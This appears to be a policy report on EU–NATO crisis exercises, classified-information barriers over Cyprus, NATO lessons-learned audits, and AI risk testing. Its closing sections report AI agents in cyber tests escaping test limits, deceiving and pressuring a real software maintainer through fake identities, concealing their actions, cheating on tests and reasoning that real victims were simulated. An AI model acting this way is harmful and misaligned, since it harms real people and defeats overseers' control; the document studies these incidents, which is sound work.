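The tests made a technical failure during play less likely, but they also made the exercise a poor guide to the first hours of a real crisis. For example, ACID users had to update their encryption keys before the tests to avoid delays. In a sudden crisis, some users' keys would be out of date. An unannounced test several months before the exercise would give a better idea of how many.

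Some support arrangements were more realistic. In the joint phase, players worked until 21:00, but the EEAS's main computer helpdesk closed at 18:00. Approval and technical support for a secure video call with NATO normally took a day, while an online campaign can spread widely in a few hours, as the false claims about the drones in Poland did. Officials also had secure telephones, which were presumably quicker.

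During the exercise, the directing staff would keep message logs and the EEAS's communications centre would count classified traffic. The centre would then report on the flow and volume of that traffic, any problems, and how staff had got round them.

An example with invented times shows how useful such records could be. NATO sends the hacking report at 09:10, the EEAS registers it at 11:40, the Commission's registry receives it at 12:05, and the official opens it at 16:30. The report takes seven hours and 20 minutes to reach the official, but the transfer between the EEAS and the Commission takes only 25 minutes of that, so a faster network would barely help. The EU would save more time by having someone available to move files across the air gap and a cleared official on duty in the energy department.

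Evaluators would need records from several organisations to find out where messages stalled in PACE17. The communications centre reported only on the systems it was responsible for, while NATO and the Commission's registry would hold other parts of the timeline. A log also cannot show whether an official understood a report or acted on it. The Council of the EU has not published the test results, logbooks or traffic figures, so outsiders do not know where the messages stalled.

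### The dispute between Türkiye and Cyprus

Better equipment would not remove the main political obstacle. In March 2003, the EU and NATO signed an agreement on exchanging classified information, which is still in force. The agreement (European Union, 2003) gives the organisation that supplies information control over who else receives it. The recipient may pass the information to any NATO member. It may pass it to EU states outside NATO only if they belong to the Partnership for Peace, NATO's cooperation programme for non-members, and have a security agreement with NATO. Sharing it with anyone else requires the supplier's consent.

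Security officials settled the technical side quickly. The Council of the European Union's *Security Standards for the Protection of Classified Information* (2003) records that the security offices of NATO, the Council and the Commission had agreed on common standards by June 2003.

NATO can give the EU a secret document, but the EU needs NATO's consent to show it to all 27 of its members. Cyprus, which joined the EU in May 2004, is the only EU country that belongs to neither NATO nor the Partnership for Peace, and it cannot join either without the agreement of every ally, including Türkiye. Because Cyprus sits on the Council's committees, it is hard for any of them to work from NATO's classified material.

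The problem was particularly awkward during Cyprus's Council presidency in the first half of 2026, because Cyprus would have led IPCR in a hybrid crisis without an automatic right to read NATO's evidence.

The dispute is much older than the agreement. Cyprus became independent in 1960 under a constitution that divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, but the arrangement soon broke down. In 1974 Türkiye sent in troops after a coup backed by the military government in Greece. Turkish forces have remained in the north, and only Türkiye recognises the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus there. Türkiye regards its action as a lawful intervention to protect Turkish Cypriots, while the Republic of Cyprus, which the rest of the EU recognises, regards it as an invasion and continuing occupation.

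Ceylan, Coşkun and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several retired Turkish ambassadors, set out Türkiye's case in *Reforming European Security*. Türkiye does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus because, in its view, a government led by Greek Cypriots contradicts the political equality on which the 1960 state was founded. It therefore resists official NATO dealings that include Cyprus. They add that Cyprus has persistently blocked Türkiye's involvement in EU security and defence.

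Türkiye also relies on the existing rules. A week after the Warsaw declaration, its *Statement of the Spokesperson of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2016) said that the declaration did not change Cyprus's position in EU–NATO cooperation, and that both organisations still had to follow the "Agreed Framework" governing their relations. On this view, joining the EU did not give Cyprus a right to NATO's classified information.

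Cyprus mainly argues that Türkiye should not benefit from EU defence cooperation while its troops occupy part of an EU member state. According to Politis' *Cyprus EU Presidency Sparks Anxiety Over Europe’s Defence Agenda*, President Nikos Christodoulides also objects that Türkiye challenges maritime zones in the eastern Mediterranean and does not fully follow EU sanctions. Cypriot officials complain that Türkiye blocks NATO from exchanging information with the European Defence Agency, which helps EU states develop military equipment together. In Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus presses ahead with EU-backed defence plans, base upgrades and Nato aspirations* (2026), Defence Minister Vasilis Palmas said Cyprus would not seek anyone's approval for its defence agreements.

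Each country can therefore obstruct the other from within the organisation that only it belongs to. Both have reasons that matter greatly to them but have little to do with ransomware or forged memos. The obstruction also harms all the other members.

In December 2025 Christodoulides said that if Turkey accepted Cyprus into the Partnership for Peace, this could lead to a gradual rapprochement, including on EU–NATO matters (Pagenews.gr, 2025). Membership would meet one of the 2003 agreement's two conditions. To meet the other, Cyprus would need a security agreement with NATO.

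Ceylan and colleagues propose that Türkiye stop insisting on Cyprus's exclusion from strategic discussions between the EU and NATO. In return, the North Atlantic Council would formally state that these discussions do not affect any ally's right to decide whom it recognises. NATO would make a security arrangement with Cyprus, and the EU would make one with Türkiye. They point out that five EU members do not recognise Kosovo but have still let the EU deal with it in practice. This is a think tank proposal, not government policy, and they expect strong opposition to it within Türkiye.

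A settlement did not look close in late 2026. In March the Turkish Cypriot foreign minister, Tahsin Ertuğruloğlu, dismissed a reported Cypriot plan to apply for NATO membership as unrealistic, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish Cypriot FM says Greek Cyprus NATO push is ‘dream’* (2026). On 24 November Christodoulides said the EU had told Türkiye's foreign minister that closer relations depended on progress over Cyprus, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides* (2026).

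### Why cooperation stays between staffs

EU and NATO officials can telephone each other, give briefings and exchange unclassified papers without any agreement between Türkiye and Cyprus. This is the main reason staff-to-staff contact has become the usual form of cooperation. *The Union, the Star and the Eagle*, an EUISS brief (Spatafora, 2026), calls such contact the main driver of the relationship.

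Meetings between the member states are much harder to arrange. Spatafora notes that joint sessions of the North Atlantic Council and the EU's Political and Security Committee resumed in 2025 after a three-year break. The one formal session in the following year was about the EU's operation in Bosnia, the only EU operation that uses NATO's assets under the "Berlin Plus" arrangements of 2003. Türkiye accepts those arrangements as part of the existing framework, which probably explains the choice of subject.

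In *Between the Berlaymont and the Glass Palace*, a report from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Ellison and Fiott (2026) warn that there is a limit to what staff can achieve without permission from above. They argue that the limited exchange between NATO and the EU leaves them with different information, which would cause difficulties in a crisis.

### What the two organisations exchange now

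The EU and NATO describe a lot of contact in their eleventh progress report, which covers June 2025 to May 2026. On disinformation, staff used the EU's Rapid Alert System and NATO's Rapid Response Group, and held their first joint conference for analysts who study foreign information manipulation. On cyber security, CERT-EU and its NATO counterpart exchanged tools and good practice. The two organisations also named contact points for a cyber crisis, so officials should already know whom to call when an attack begins.

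These channels are still divided by subject, and the report does not describe a shared channel that would carry alerts about the ransomware and the forged memo together.

The number of formal briefings is growing slowly. By May 2025, NATO and the EU had counted more than 325 briefings to each other's committees since the 2016 Warsaw declaration. A year later the total was more than 340, which suggests roughly 15 briefings in the latest year across all subjects, from space to medical supplies. The count leaves out most everyday contact between staff and does not show whether anyone learned anything useful from the briefings.

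NATO's *Tenth progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* describes a better example of officials sharing judgements on a crisis. NATO officials joined an IPCR roundtable during IR24, and officials from the Commission, the EEAS and the Council's secretariat attended the North Atlantic Council during CMX25. Each side explained how its organisation might respond to the scenario. Governments heard from the other organisation during the exercises but did not negotiate with its members.

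The tenth report also describes Parallel and Coordinated Assessments, which EU and NATO intelligence staff prepare on the same subject. As the name suggests, each side probably writes its own assessment and the two then compare conclusions, so neither has to hand over all its sources. The two staffs released one on threats to critical infrastructure in July 2024 and planned others on cyber threats and space for 2025. The method would suit two teams assessing an AI model, since they could compare their judgements of the risk while keeping their most dangerous test details private.

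The eleventh report does not mention these assessments, although both planned ones fell within the period it covers. It also does not discuss the exchange of classified information in general. The work may have continued without publicity, so the omission is not evidence that it stopped.

### What remains blocked

Spatafora finds that disputes between member states still restrict the exchange of classified information and prevent formal joint planning. EU staff also have no access to the classified parts of NATO's defence planning, through which the alliance decides what forces it needs. Some allies get round this by inviting EU staff to their own planning consultations with NATO, which depends on each government's goodwill.

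NATO has given the EU a set of unclassified technical standards, and Ukrinform's *NATO starts sharing classified data with EU, defense industry*, citing Bloomberg, reported that NATO would gradually release classified ones too. These standards cover matters such as ammunition calibres and military terms. They could help the EU align its rules on radio frequencies, but would not help anyone decide whether a ship had cut a cable on purpose.

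National governments can avoid part of the problem because officials in the 23 countries that belong to both organisations can see information from each. Ellison and Fiott note that seven of those countries, including France, Germany and Poland, send the same military representative to both organisations' military committees. An official in Warsaw might therefore have all the evidence while the EU and NATO staffs in Brussels each have only part of it. She can use it to shape Poland's position, but she may not be free to show the EU's analysts what NATO has found.

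A settlement over Cyprus would remove the largest formal obstacle, but it would not make every government willing to share. Ellison and Fiott report that many governments hesitate to give sensitive intelligence even to their EU partners because they fear leaks.

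## Recording lessons and acting on them

Suppose PACE17 had exposed a delay like the one in the invented example, where a hacking report took more than seven hours to reach the Commission official who needed it. The EU would benefit from discovering the delay only if somebody recorded it, found the cause and changed something, such as the duty roster. The Council of the EU's instructions to players describe how the EU planned to record such problems.

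### The EU's reporting chain for PACE17

The EEAS, the Commission and the Council's secretariat would each collect and analyse lessons from their own players, and the directing staff would do the same for the planning and running of the exercise. An observation form was available for lessons that mattered at the political and strategic level. Anyone who used it had to consider its classification carefully, presumably because a description of a weakness can itself be sensitive.

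The observations would then go into a series of reports:

1. By 21 October 2017, ten days after the exercise ended, everyone in the training audience had to send a First Impression Report to the lead official at the EEAS, either individually or as a team. Member states could send one too, but did not have to.
2. The responsible officials in the three institutions would use these reports to draft a Final Exercise Report.
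3. National officials in the Politico-Military Group, one of the Council's working groups, would hold a post-exercise discussion of the draft and agree on a text.
4. The Political and Security Committee would take note of the agreed report within five weeks of that discussion.
5. The officials conducting the exercise could then send the report to COREPER, the main committee of the member states' ambassadors. This step was optional.

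The timetable also included an exchange of lessons with NATO. It fixed only the first deadline and gave no dates for the draft, the discussion or the exchange.

The First Impression Report's eleven headings covered general comments, participation, whether the exercise had achieved its aim and its objectives, planning, documents, the conduct of the exercise, communications, the EU's part in each phase, crisis management procedures, and recommendations. The late hacking report would fit under communications, which had a subheading for the flow of information.

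Much of the form concerned the exercise rather than the EU's response to a crisis. Planning had five subheadings, including one for financing, while crisis management procedures had none. No heading mentioned NATO, although PACE17's stated aim was to improve cooperation with NATO's staff. Players could still raise cooperation with NATO under the heading for the exercise's aim, but someone filling in a form after a long fortnight is likely to answer only the questions on it.

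The chain ended when the ambassadors took note of the report, meaning they acknowledged it without committing anyone to act on it. The instructions did not name anyone to carry out the recommendations, set a deadline, or arrange a later check. Other EU procedures may cover these steps.

### Evaluating procedures but not individuals

The Council of the EU told players that evaluators would assess "procedures and processes, not individuals". The main benefit of this rule is that players can be more honest about their mistakes. An official who opened the hacking report four hours late is more likely to admit it, and so give the EU useful information, if doing so cannot affect her career. The rule also makes it easier to persuade senior people to take part, since few would volunteer for a public test of their judgement. In the JATEC contest, judges scored the teams, which made the results easier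 to compare but gave players a reason to try to look good.

A procedure is difficult to evaluate on its own because its success often depends on who uses it. Suppose the hacking report arrives quickly because the duty officer used to work in the Commission's registry and knows whom to telephone. The evaluators record that the procedure worked, but after she moves to another job, the next urgent report takes all day. Evaluators can also wrongly blame the procedure. If an officer ignores a clear instruction and they are not allowed to criticise him, they might recommend rewriting the instruction.

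Evaluators can reduce both risks without naming anyone by recording a player's role, training and time in the post, and by giving a second player the same event to see whether the result changes. The rule against naming people is hardest to apply at senior levels, where there may be only one person in the role. If the response to a crisis stalled because a director-general could not decide, evaluators would probably write that the decision procedure needed clarifying.

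### The report on the 2018 exercise

The public record of what officials learned about working with NATO during the EU-led exercise of November 2018 consists largely of a cover note. The Council of the EU's *EU HEX ML 18 (PACE) Final Exercise Report (FER) on EU-NATO interaction* (2019), dated 21 June 2019, is a three-paragraph request for COREPER to take note of the report, which is classified "restricted". The note lists the groups that had agreed to the report and the parts of NATO that would receive it (the international staff, the international military staff and the command structures), but it includes none of the report's findings.

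The note gives an obviously wrong year for the report's approval. It states that the Politico-Military Group and a group responsible for IPCR agreed the report on 22 May 2018, and that the Political and Security Committee took note of it a week later. But the main week of the exercise began only on 19 November 2018, as Agence Europe's *Civil-military crisis management exercise launched on Monday* confirms. The year should evidently be 2019, which also matches the report's document number. On that reading, officials took six months to agree the report and another month to put it before COREPER.

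The report went to NATO's staffs and not directly to its member governments, as is usual in EU–NATO cooperation. The report's title suggests that the EU wrote up its internal lessons separately, which would have let it show NATO the lessons about their joint work without revealing everything else that went wrong.

There is good reason to keep such a report from the public, since a list of weaknesses in Europe's crisis response would help an attacker. That reason does not apply to the number of recommendations or the share that officials have carried out, but the EU does not appear to have published either figure for any edition of PACE. NATO has published comparable figures for its military exercises.

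### When a lesson counts as learned

NATO distinguishes between a lesson identified and a lesson learned. The process starts with an observation, a documented comment on something a person saw or heard. The observation becomes a lesson identified when staff have analysed it, established the root cause, defined a remedy and named the authority that can order it. It becomes a lesson learned only when that authority has approved the remedy and somebody has carried it out.

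In the example, "the report arrived late" is an observation. It becomes a lesson identified once staff establish that the energy department had no cleared official on duty, propose a new roster and work out who can impose it. It becomes a lesson learned once the roster is in force. By this definition, the reporting chain for PACE17 could produce only lessons identified.

The distinction stops an organisation from treating a well-written report as an improvement. But a lesson learned shows that someone made a change, not that the change worked. The energy department could have a new roster and still receive its reports seven hours late. NATO's process includes a validation step "when necessary", but its rules do not require commands to test a remedy in another exercise before they call a lesson "learned".

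### What NATO's auditors found

The International Board of Auditors for NATO examined this process in an audit completed in March 2016 and released as NATO's *IBAN Performance Audit Report on the Need to Improve the Effectiveness* (2017). The auditors studied the records of five major military exercises from 2013 and 2014, visited headquarters and interviewed officials. The commands had identified 142 lessons in those exercises and formally learned three of them.

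Some of the lessons were important. One headquarters found that its task force had no team to track civilian casualties. Another found that it had not updated its cyber procedures for the exercise and that some of the tasks in them were undefined.

The figure of three probably understates how much the commands improved. They had reported some of the other lessons as addressed or closed, and the headquarters in Naples had an internal team that fixed problems quickly without the formal paperwork. This is sensible for urgent faults, but other headquarters cannot copy the fixes if they are not recorded.

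The auditors traced many of the delays to unclear authority. During an exercise, headquarters from both of NATO's strategic commands work in a single chain of command, but afterwards they return to their separate ones. Headquarters under Allied Command Operations did not have to carry out remedies that Allied Command Transformation had approved. Nobody was responsible for tracking the lessons from an exercise across all the commands that had taken part.

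Staffing made this worse. In practice, reporting an observation was optional, and officials said people were busy, forgot the details or chose not to report. Some lessons officers arrived without training and could spend a third of their posting learning the job. The auditors could not get information about one exercise because the officer who knew about it had left NATO.

A board of the allies' representatives called the findings "of considerable concern". The strategic commands had begun to draw up an action plan, with 56 actions due by 2019, and in September 2017 the North Atlantic Council asked one of its committees to monitor the plan.

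The auditors returned to the subject in April 2023. Their results, in NATO's *IBAN Follow Up Performance Audit Report on the Lessons Learned Process* (2025), show that the commands had not fully carried out any of the seven recommendations from 2016:

| Recommendation in 2016 | Rating in 2023 | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Clear guidance on reports and on who answers to whom | Progress | Better directives, but delays in updating the policies above them |
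| More involvement by senior leaders, and measures of performance | Progress | Annual reports, and a board of chiefs of staff that first met in December 2021 |
| Detailed instructions on which lessons to share | Progress | Plans for collecting lessons in recent exercises, although the rules did not require them |
| Fewer duplicate databases | Progress | One official portal, but several headquarters still sorted observations in other tools first |
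| One party responsible for following up each exercise | Limited progress | Still nobody |
| Checks that commands include findings from their internal reviews | Limited progress | Four of six commands said they did, but nobody above them checked regularly |
| A common standard for the quality of data | Limited progress | Training and a handbook, which staff did not have to follow |

The commands had formally learned 85 of the 152 lessons identified in selected exercises from 2019 and 2020, or 56%, compared with 2% in the first audit. The samples come from different exercises, and better record-keeping may explain part of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain all of such a large change.

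Many observations never got that far. In December 2021, 1,309 had been in the portal for more than a year without progress. One reason may be the way headquarters ask each other for help. A headquarters that wants another to act sends the other's chief of staff a signed letter. The recipient can approve the remedy or "note" it and take no further action. The late hacking report could easily be noted and left there, because it involves several organisations.

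Some problems also recurred. In the records of a major 2021 exercise, the auditors found a lesson about disconnected information tools that limited sharing and made staff enter data twice. The auditors had reported the same problem in 2016.

Their broadest criticism was that the commands had no baseline or agreed measures for judging whether lessons were improving NATO's training or readiness. Without these, the commands could not tell whether the "immense effort" of collecting lessons was worthwhile.

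The allies took two years to deal with the second audit. Their representatives discussed it in December 2024, welcomed the progress on four recommendations, and expressed concern about the other three. The strategic commands replied that they had made significant improvements since 2023, including a revised exercise manual, but accepted that data quality was still a challenge. In April 2025 the North Atlantic Council approved the board's conclusions without a meeting, under a procedure that treats silence as consent. Its published decision did not say who must act or set a deadline, although the auditors had asked for both.

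The commands may well have improved since the auditors finished collecting evidence in February 2023. But in June 2026 the NATO-accredited Civil-Military Cooperation Centre of Excellence still recommended a "living" store of lessons across Allied Command Operations, to help information move between levels and to capture good practice from exercises (*NATO CIMIC Analysis and Assessment Capability*, 2026). NATO's existing portal is supposed to do much of this already.

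### Whether the audits covered CMX

Neither audit mentions CMX. Both examined NATO's military training and exercise programme, which the strategic commands manage, and the first looked in detail only at the five military exercises. NATO headquarters directs CMX under the Secretary General's supervision, according to the Hungarian Ministry of Defence's account of CMX25. The 2% and 56% figures therefore don't measure the share of CMX lessons that NATO learns, and no comparable figure for CMX is public.

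CMX appears to have its own arrangements. The Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC), a NATO body in Lisbon, wrote in a newsletter archived in 2013 that it had helped NATO headquarters draw lessons from the exercises (JALLC). In their plan for 2021 to 2025, the strategic commands also aimed to bring NATO headquarters into the system for overseeing lessons, which suggests that headquarters had been outside it.

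Some of the auditors' findings probably apply to CMX anyway. The strategic commands take part in it, military staff rotate through NATO headquarters too, and nobody there can order an ally's ministries to change their procedures. A lesson about a slow national decision would lead to change only if that government chose to act on it.

### JALLC's findings from the 2025 exercises

JALLC has published summaries of two reports on NATO's large military exercises of 2025. The full reports are available only to people with the right clearance. Neither report is about CMX, but both deal with headquarters that have to share information and make decisions together.

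The first, JALLC's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2025* (2025), looked at how SHAPE, the strategic headquarters that leads Allied Command Operations, worked with the United States European Command. More than 4,800 people took part in the exercise, which simulated a complex pre-war crisis. JALLC's analysts observed events where the two headquarters interacted and interviewed participants. This method avoids one of the problems the auditors described, because it does not depend on busy staff choosing to submit observations.

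The analysts found many good practices, especially where the staff had prepared thoroughly. Some of these were only habits, and JALLC recommended making them standard procedure by writing them into NATO's directives. It also recommended further developing and testing the liaison arrangements between the headquarters. The software for exchanging data between allies worked but could be improved.

For the second report, *Analysis of Lessons from Exercises STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2025 and STEADFAST DUEL 2025* (2026), JALLC reviewed the lessons that staff had entered in the portal after the two exercises. JALLC describes STEADFAST DUEL 2025 as the first Article 5 exercise to involve all 32 allies. According to the report, NATO needs to keep improving its structures, procedures and workforce to integrate cyber and space operations with the rest of a campaign. Other findings concerned the flow of information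 between SHAPE and the American command, and the need to assess signs of escalation properly.

These public findings are too general to show what went wrong. A need to "better integrate" cyber operations could mean that cyber specialists received information late, that commanders ignored their advice, or that there were too few of them. But NATO asked for the second report to support its 2026 exercises, and JALLC finished it that February, early enough for planners to use the lessons while many of the people involved were probably still in their posts.

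### Do the exercises improve real responses?

Officials often say that exercises improve crisis decision-making. At the planning conference for the next CMX, Hungary's deputy defence minister, Tamás Vargha, said that top-level exercises play a significant role in doing so, according to the Hungarian Ministry of Defence (2025). He may be right, but he was opening a conference about such an exercise and offered no measurement of the improvement.

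Changes to procedures are better evidence. The clearest EU case is the revised protocol for countering hybrid threats, although it appeared five and a half years after PACE17 and the European Commission did not say which of the changes came from PACE. NATO's auditors found a more specific example in the guidance for the alliance's 2016 exercises, an instruction to start finding forces for live exercises two or three years in advance. That change improves exercises, but its effect on a real crisis would be indirect at best. Officials also told the auditors that lessons had informed NATO's plans and force standards.

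Even a change traceable to an exercise may not help. For example, the revised protocol no longer spells out the route from an early warning to a recommendation, which could slow one part of the response in a future crisis.

Dyson, Tull and van der Vorm (2025), in *Battlefield knowledge and barracks reality*, studied how the Netherlands Army adopted NATO's lessons process and found existing explanations of military learning inadequate. Garcia de Paredes (2020), in *Why Are Lessons Not Learned*, wrote as a JALLC officer that an organisation's tools may work well internally but cause difficulties when it wants to share its lessons with others. This matters for PACE because the EU and NATO each record their own lessons and then exchange them. Neither work measures whether people who have taken part in a crisis exercise handle a real crisis better.

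Measuring that would require comparing how quickly officials connect similar events before and after training, or how quickly trained and untrained groups connect the same events. Neither the EU nor NATO appears to have published either kind of test for PACE or CMX.

Friends of Europe, a Brussels think tank, has tried something close to the first method. Its *Testing resilience to hybrid threats* describes an online tabletop exercise for officials from the EU, NATO and national authorities, along with people from business and the media. One purpose of the exercise was to assess whether weaknesses identified in a 2019 exercise had improved. Official exercises could usefully include the same check. The comparison is reliable only if the two exercises are similar enough, because an easier scenario or more experienced players could look like progress.

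Real crises are a poor substitute for a planned comparison. Twenty-four of the EU's 27 members took part in Integrated Resolve 2024, leaving only three for comparison. Those three may have stayed out because they had fewer staff or were busy with something else, and either could also affect how they handle the next crisis.

A planned comparison could be small. Before the next Integrated Resolve, the organisers could give ten national teams a short set of ambiguous reports and record how long each team took to warn the others. They could choose five at random for extra practice, then give all ten a similar set six months later. Ten teams would be too few to detect a small effect, but the organisers would at least have the kind of baseline that NATO's auditors could not find.

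### The case for rehearsal without scores

Many people who run these exercises would say that the main benefit, which such measurements miss, is the relationships that participants form. After a week solving a fictional crisis together, officials know whom to call in a real one, and may trust what that person tells them. Friends of Europe (2020) called these relationships "connective tissue" and argued that NATO and the EU should build more of it by involving private companies in their exercises. In the port example, the port operator and the cable's owner would probably notice the attack before any ministry did, so a contact at either could save hours.

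The argument is particularly strong for the EU and NATO because their formal channels are often blocked, and a telephone call between two officials who know each other may be the fastest legal way to compare what they know. JALLC's finding that some good practices existed only as habits also supports the argument, because a check of written procedures would have missed them.

The contacts officials make during an exercise do not last long, because many officials will have changed posts before the next one. Organisers could measure the benefit of these contacts by asking officials before an exercise, just after it and a year later to name their counterparts in the other organisation and say when they last spoke to them.

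## How AI models are now assessed for influence and cyber attack risks

AI companies and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Tests for cyber attacks and persuasion use such different methods that different specialists usually run them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside a British government department, does both kinds of work and publishes its persuasion studies under a separate heading, "Human Influence".

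### Testing for cyber attacks

A cyber test usually has a clear right answer. In a capture-the-flag challenge, assessors hide a piece of data, the flag, in a computer system and ask the model to retrieve it. A cyber range is a larger version, a simulated network where the model has to complete many steps in sequence. The model works as an agent, meaning it runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next action without a person directing it.

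In spring 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

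These scores depend partly on the assessors. UK AISI has found that giving agents more computing power changes their measured ability, so an assessor who uses little computing power may underestimate a model. In July 2026 the institute also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests. Someone has to read the record of what a model did, because a model can capture a flag without solving the problem as intended.

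### Testing for persuasion

Persuasion tests require human participants. UK AISI's largest study, published in *Science* in December 2025, involved 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model that tried to change their minds, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group.

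Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy, based on a check of more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims.

Assessors who test only the released version of a model may therefore miss much of what a determined propagandist could get from it. The study also measured something narrower than an influence operation, because its participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot. In an influence operation, people may see a forged memo without having agreed to take part, because fake accounts have spread it. A model could be mediocre in conversation but very useful for running those accounts.

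Persuasion studies also take longer than cyber tests. Assessors can rerun a cyber range test overnight, but researchers studying persuasion have to recruit participants, protect them from harm and correct any false claims they have heard. A company about to release a model may therefore have the cyber results long before it knows much about how persuasive the model is.

### Which risks the rules cover

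The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers both influence and cyber attack risks. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models and names four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

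Developers' own frameworks were less consistent in 2025. OpenAI's April framework tracked cyber security but dropped persuasion, which the company left to its usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind set thresholds for cyber attacks and, from September, for harmful manipulation. Anthropic promised to investigate cyber abilities but made no commitment on persuasion, which it thought was not yet well enough understood. Companies often revise these documents, so later versions may divide the risks differently.

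None of these 2025 documents appears to require testing cyber attacks and manipulation together. The code comes closest, because it calls for open-ended testing that could reveal unexpected behaviour. A developer could use that provision to justify a joint test, but could also comply by assessing each risk separately, and so miss two moderate abilities that are dangerous in combination.

### Joint testing by government institutes

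Government institutes from different countries already test AI models together. Their international network formed in November 2024. Its third joint exercise, which UK AISI reported in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led a strand on cyber security. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

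The laboratories shared tasks from public tests and ran them on their own equipment. They mainly aimed to improve testing methods, so they paid more attention to differences in procedure than to which model scored best. These differences matter a great deal for agents. If one laboratory allows ten attempts and another allows three, the same model can look much more dangerous in the first laboratory's results.

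This arrangement resembles PACE, in which each organisation also runs its own exercise and shares its lessons afterwards, but the laboratories had the advantage of working on the same tasks. Their exercise still kept the specialisms apart, with fraud and cyber attacks in different strands. Fraud was the closest subject to influence operations because it depends on deceiving people.

The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members discussed points of agreement and open questions early in 2026 and met again in Seoul that summer. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models. UK AISI has not mentioned a similar joint test of persuasion in its published updates.

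Its closest thing to a combined assessment was a framework, published in early 2026, for measuring how much text-based models help criminals in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The framework follows a crime through its stages, which reflects how an attacker works better than scoring each skill separately.

Governments have also held table-top exercises on AI incidents, but have mainly treated these incidents as a cyber security problem. The US cyber security agency, CISA, held two exercises with AI companies in 2024, neither of them about influence operations. In January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents.

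### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during a test designed only for cyber attacks, a model combined a cyber attack with an attempt to influence people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. To measure the models' full abilities, it had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

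On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff found that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It had researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also messaged other people to try to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

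The maintainer refused. The institute stopped all runs within an hour of the alert, warned those affected, and found no evidence of real-world harm. It later identified 19 actions in ten runs that went beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5, which had not been told to deceive anyone, did so as a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible within the permitted limits, but similar behaviour occurred in runs with complete instructions. The institute had not explicitly prohibited social engineering (manipulating people to get past a security measure) because it had not thought this necessary.

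Readers would learn very little about this episode from a capture-the-flag score. Cyber specialists could judge whether the malicious code would have worked, but people who study influence operations are better placed to judge whether the fake supporters would have convinced a more tired or trusting maintainer. Influence researchers might also have asked, before the test began, what an agent with internet access could do with a new social media account.

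The maintainer's caution prevented a worse outcome, which the institute acknowledged was only narrowly avoided in several cases. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. This human oversight is similar to the role of the directing staff in a NATO exercise.

### What the October investigations found

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

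During the incident, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explained the attack by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. An AI tool simulated everything that followed, so nobody could be harmed.

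With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. Yet when they gave it the same information and asked directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Most of the other models they tested this way showed a similar gap between their answers and actions.

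The model's reasons were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the invalid arguments that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers interpreted this as "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task.

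This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because it relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not show what caused its behaviour. The replay is stronger evidence that a model's correct answer to a question about harm does not show how it will act several hours into a difficult task. Assessors of influence risks who rely on interviews with a model could also wrongly assume that it will act in line with its answers.

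Anthropic found similar reasoning when it investigated four other incidents in which its models reached real systems during cyber tests. An outside company had built those tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also concluded, from the model's reasoning, that everything was simulated.

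Outside tests, AI agents have also tried to influence people. Anthropic (2026) described a case in which a volunteer rejected an AI agent's code for a widely used software library, and the agent published an article attacking him personally to make him change his mind. The case involved no cyber attack, but the agent targeted the same kind of person for the same reason.

### Testing the same behaviour in simulation

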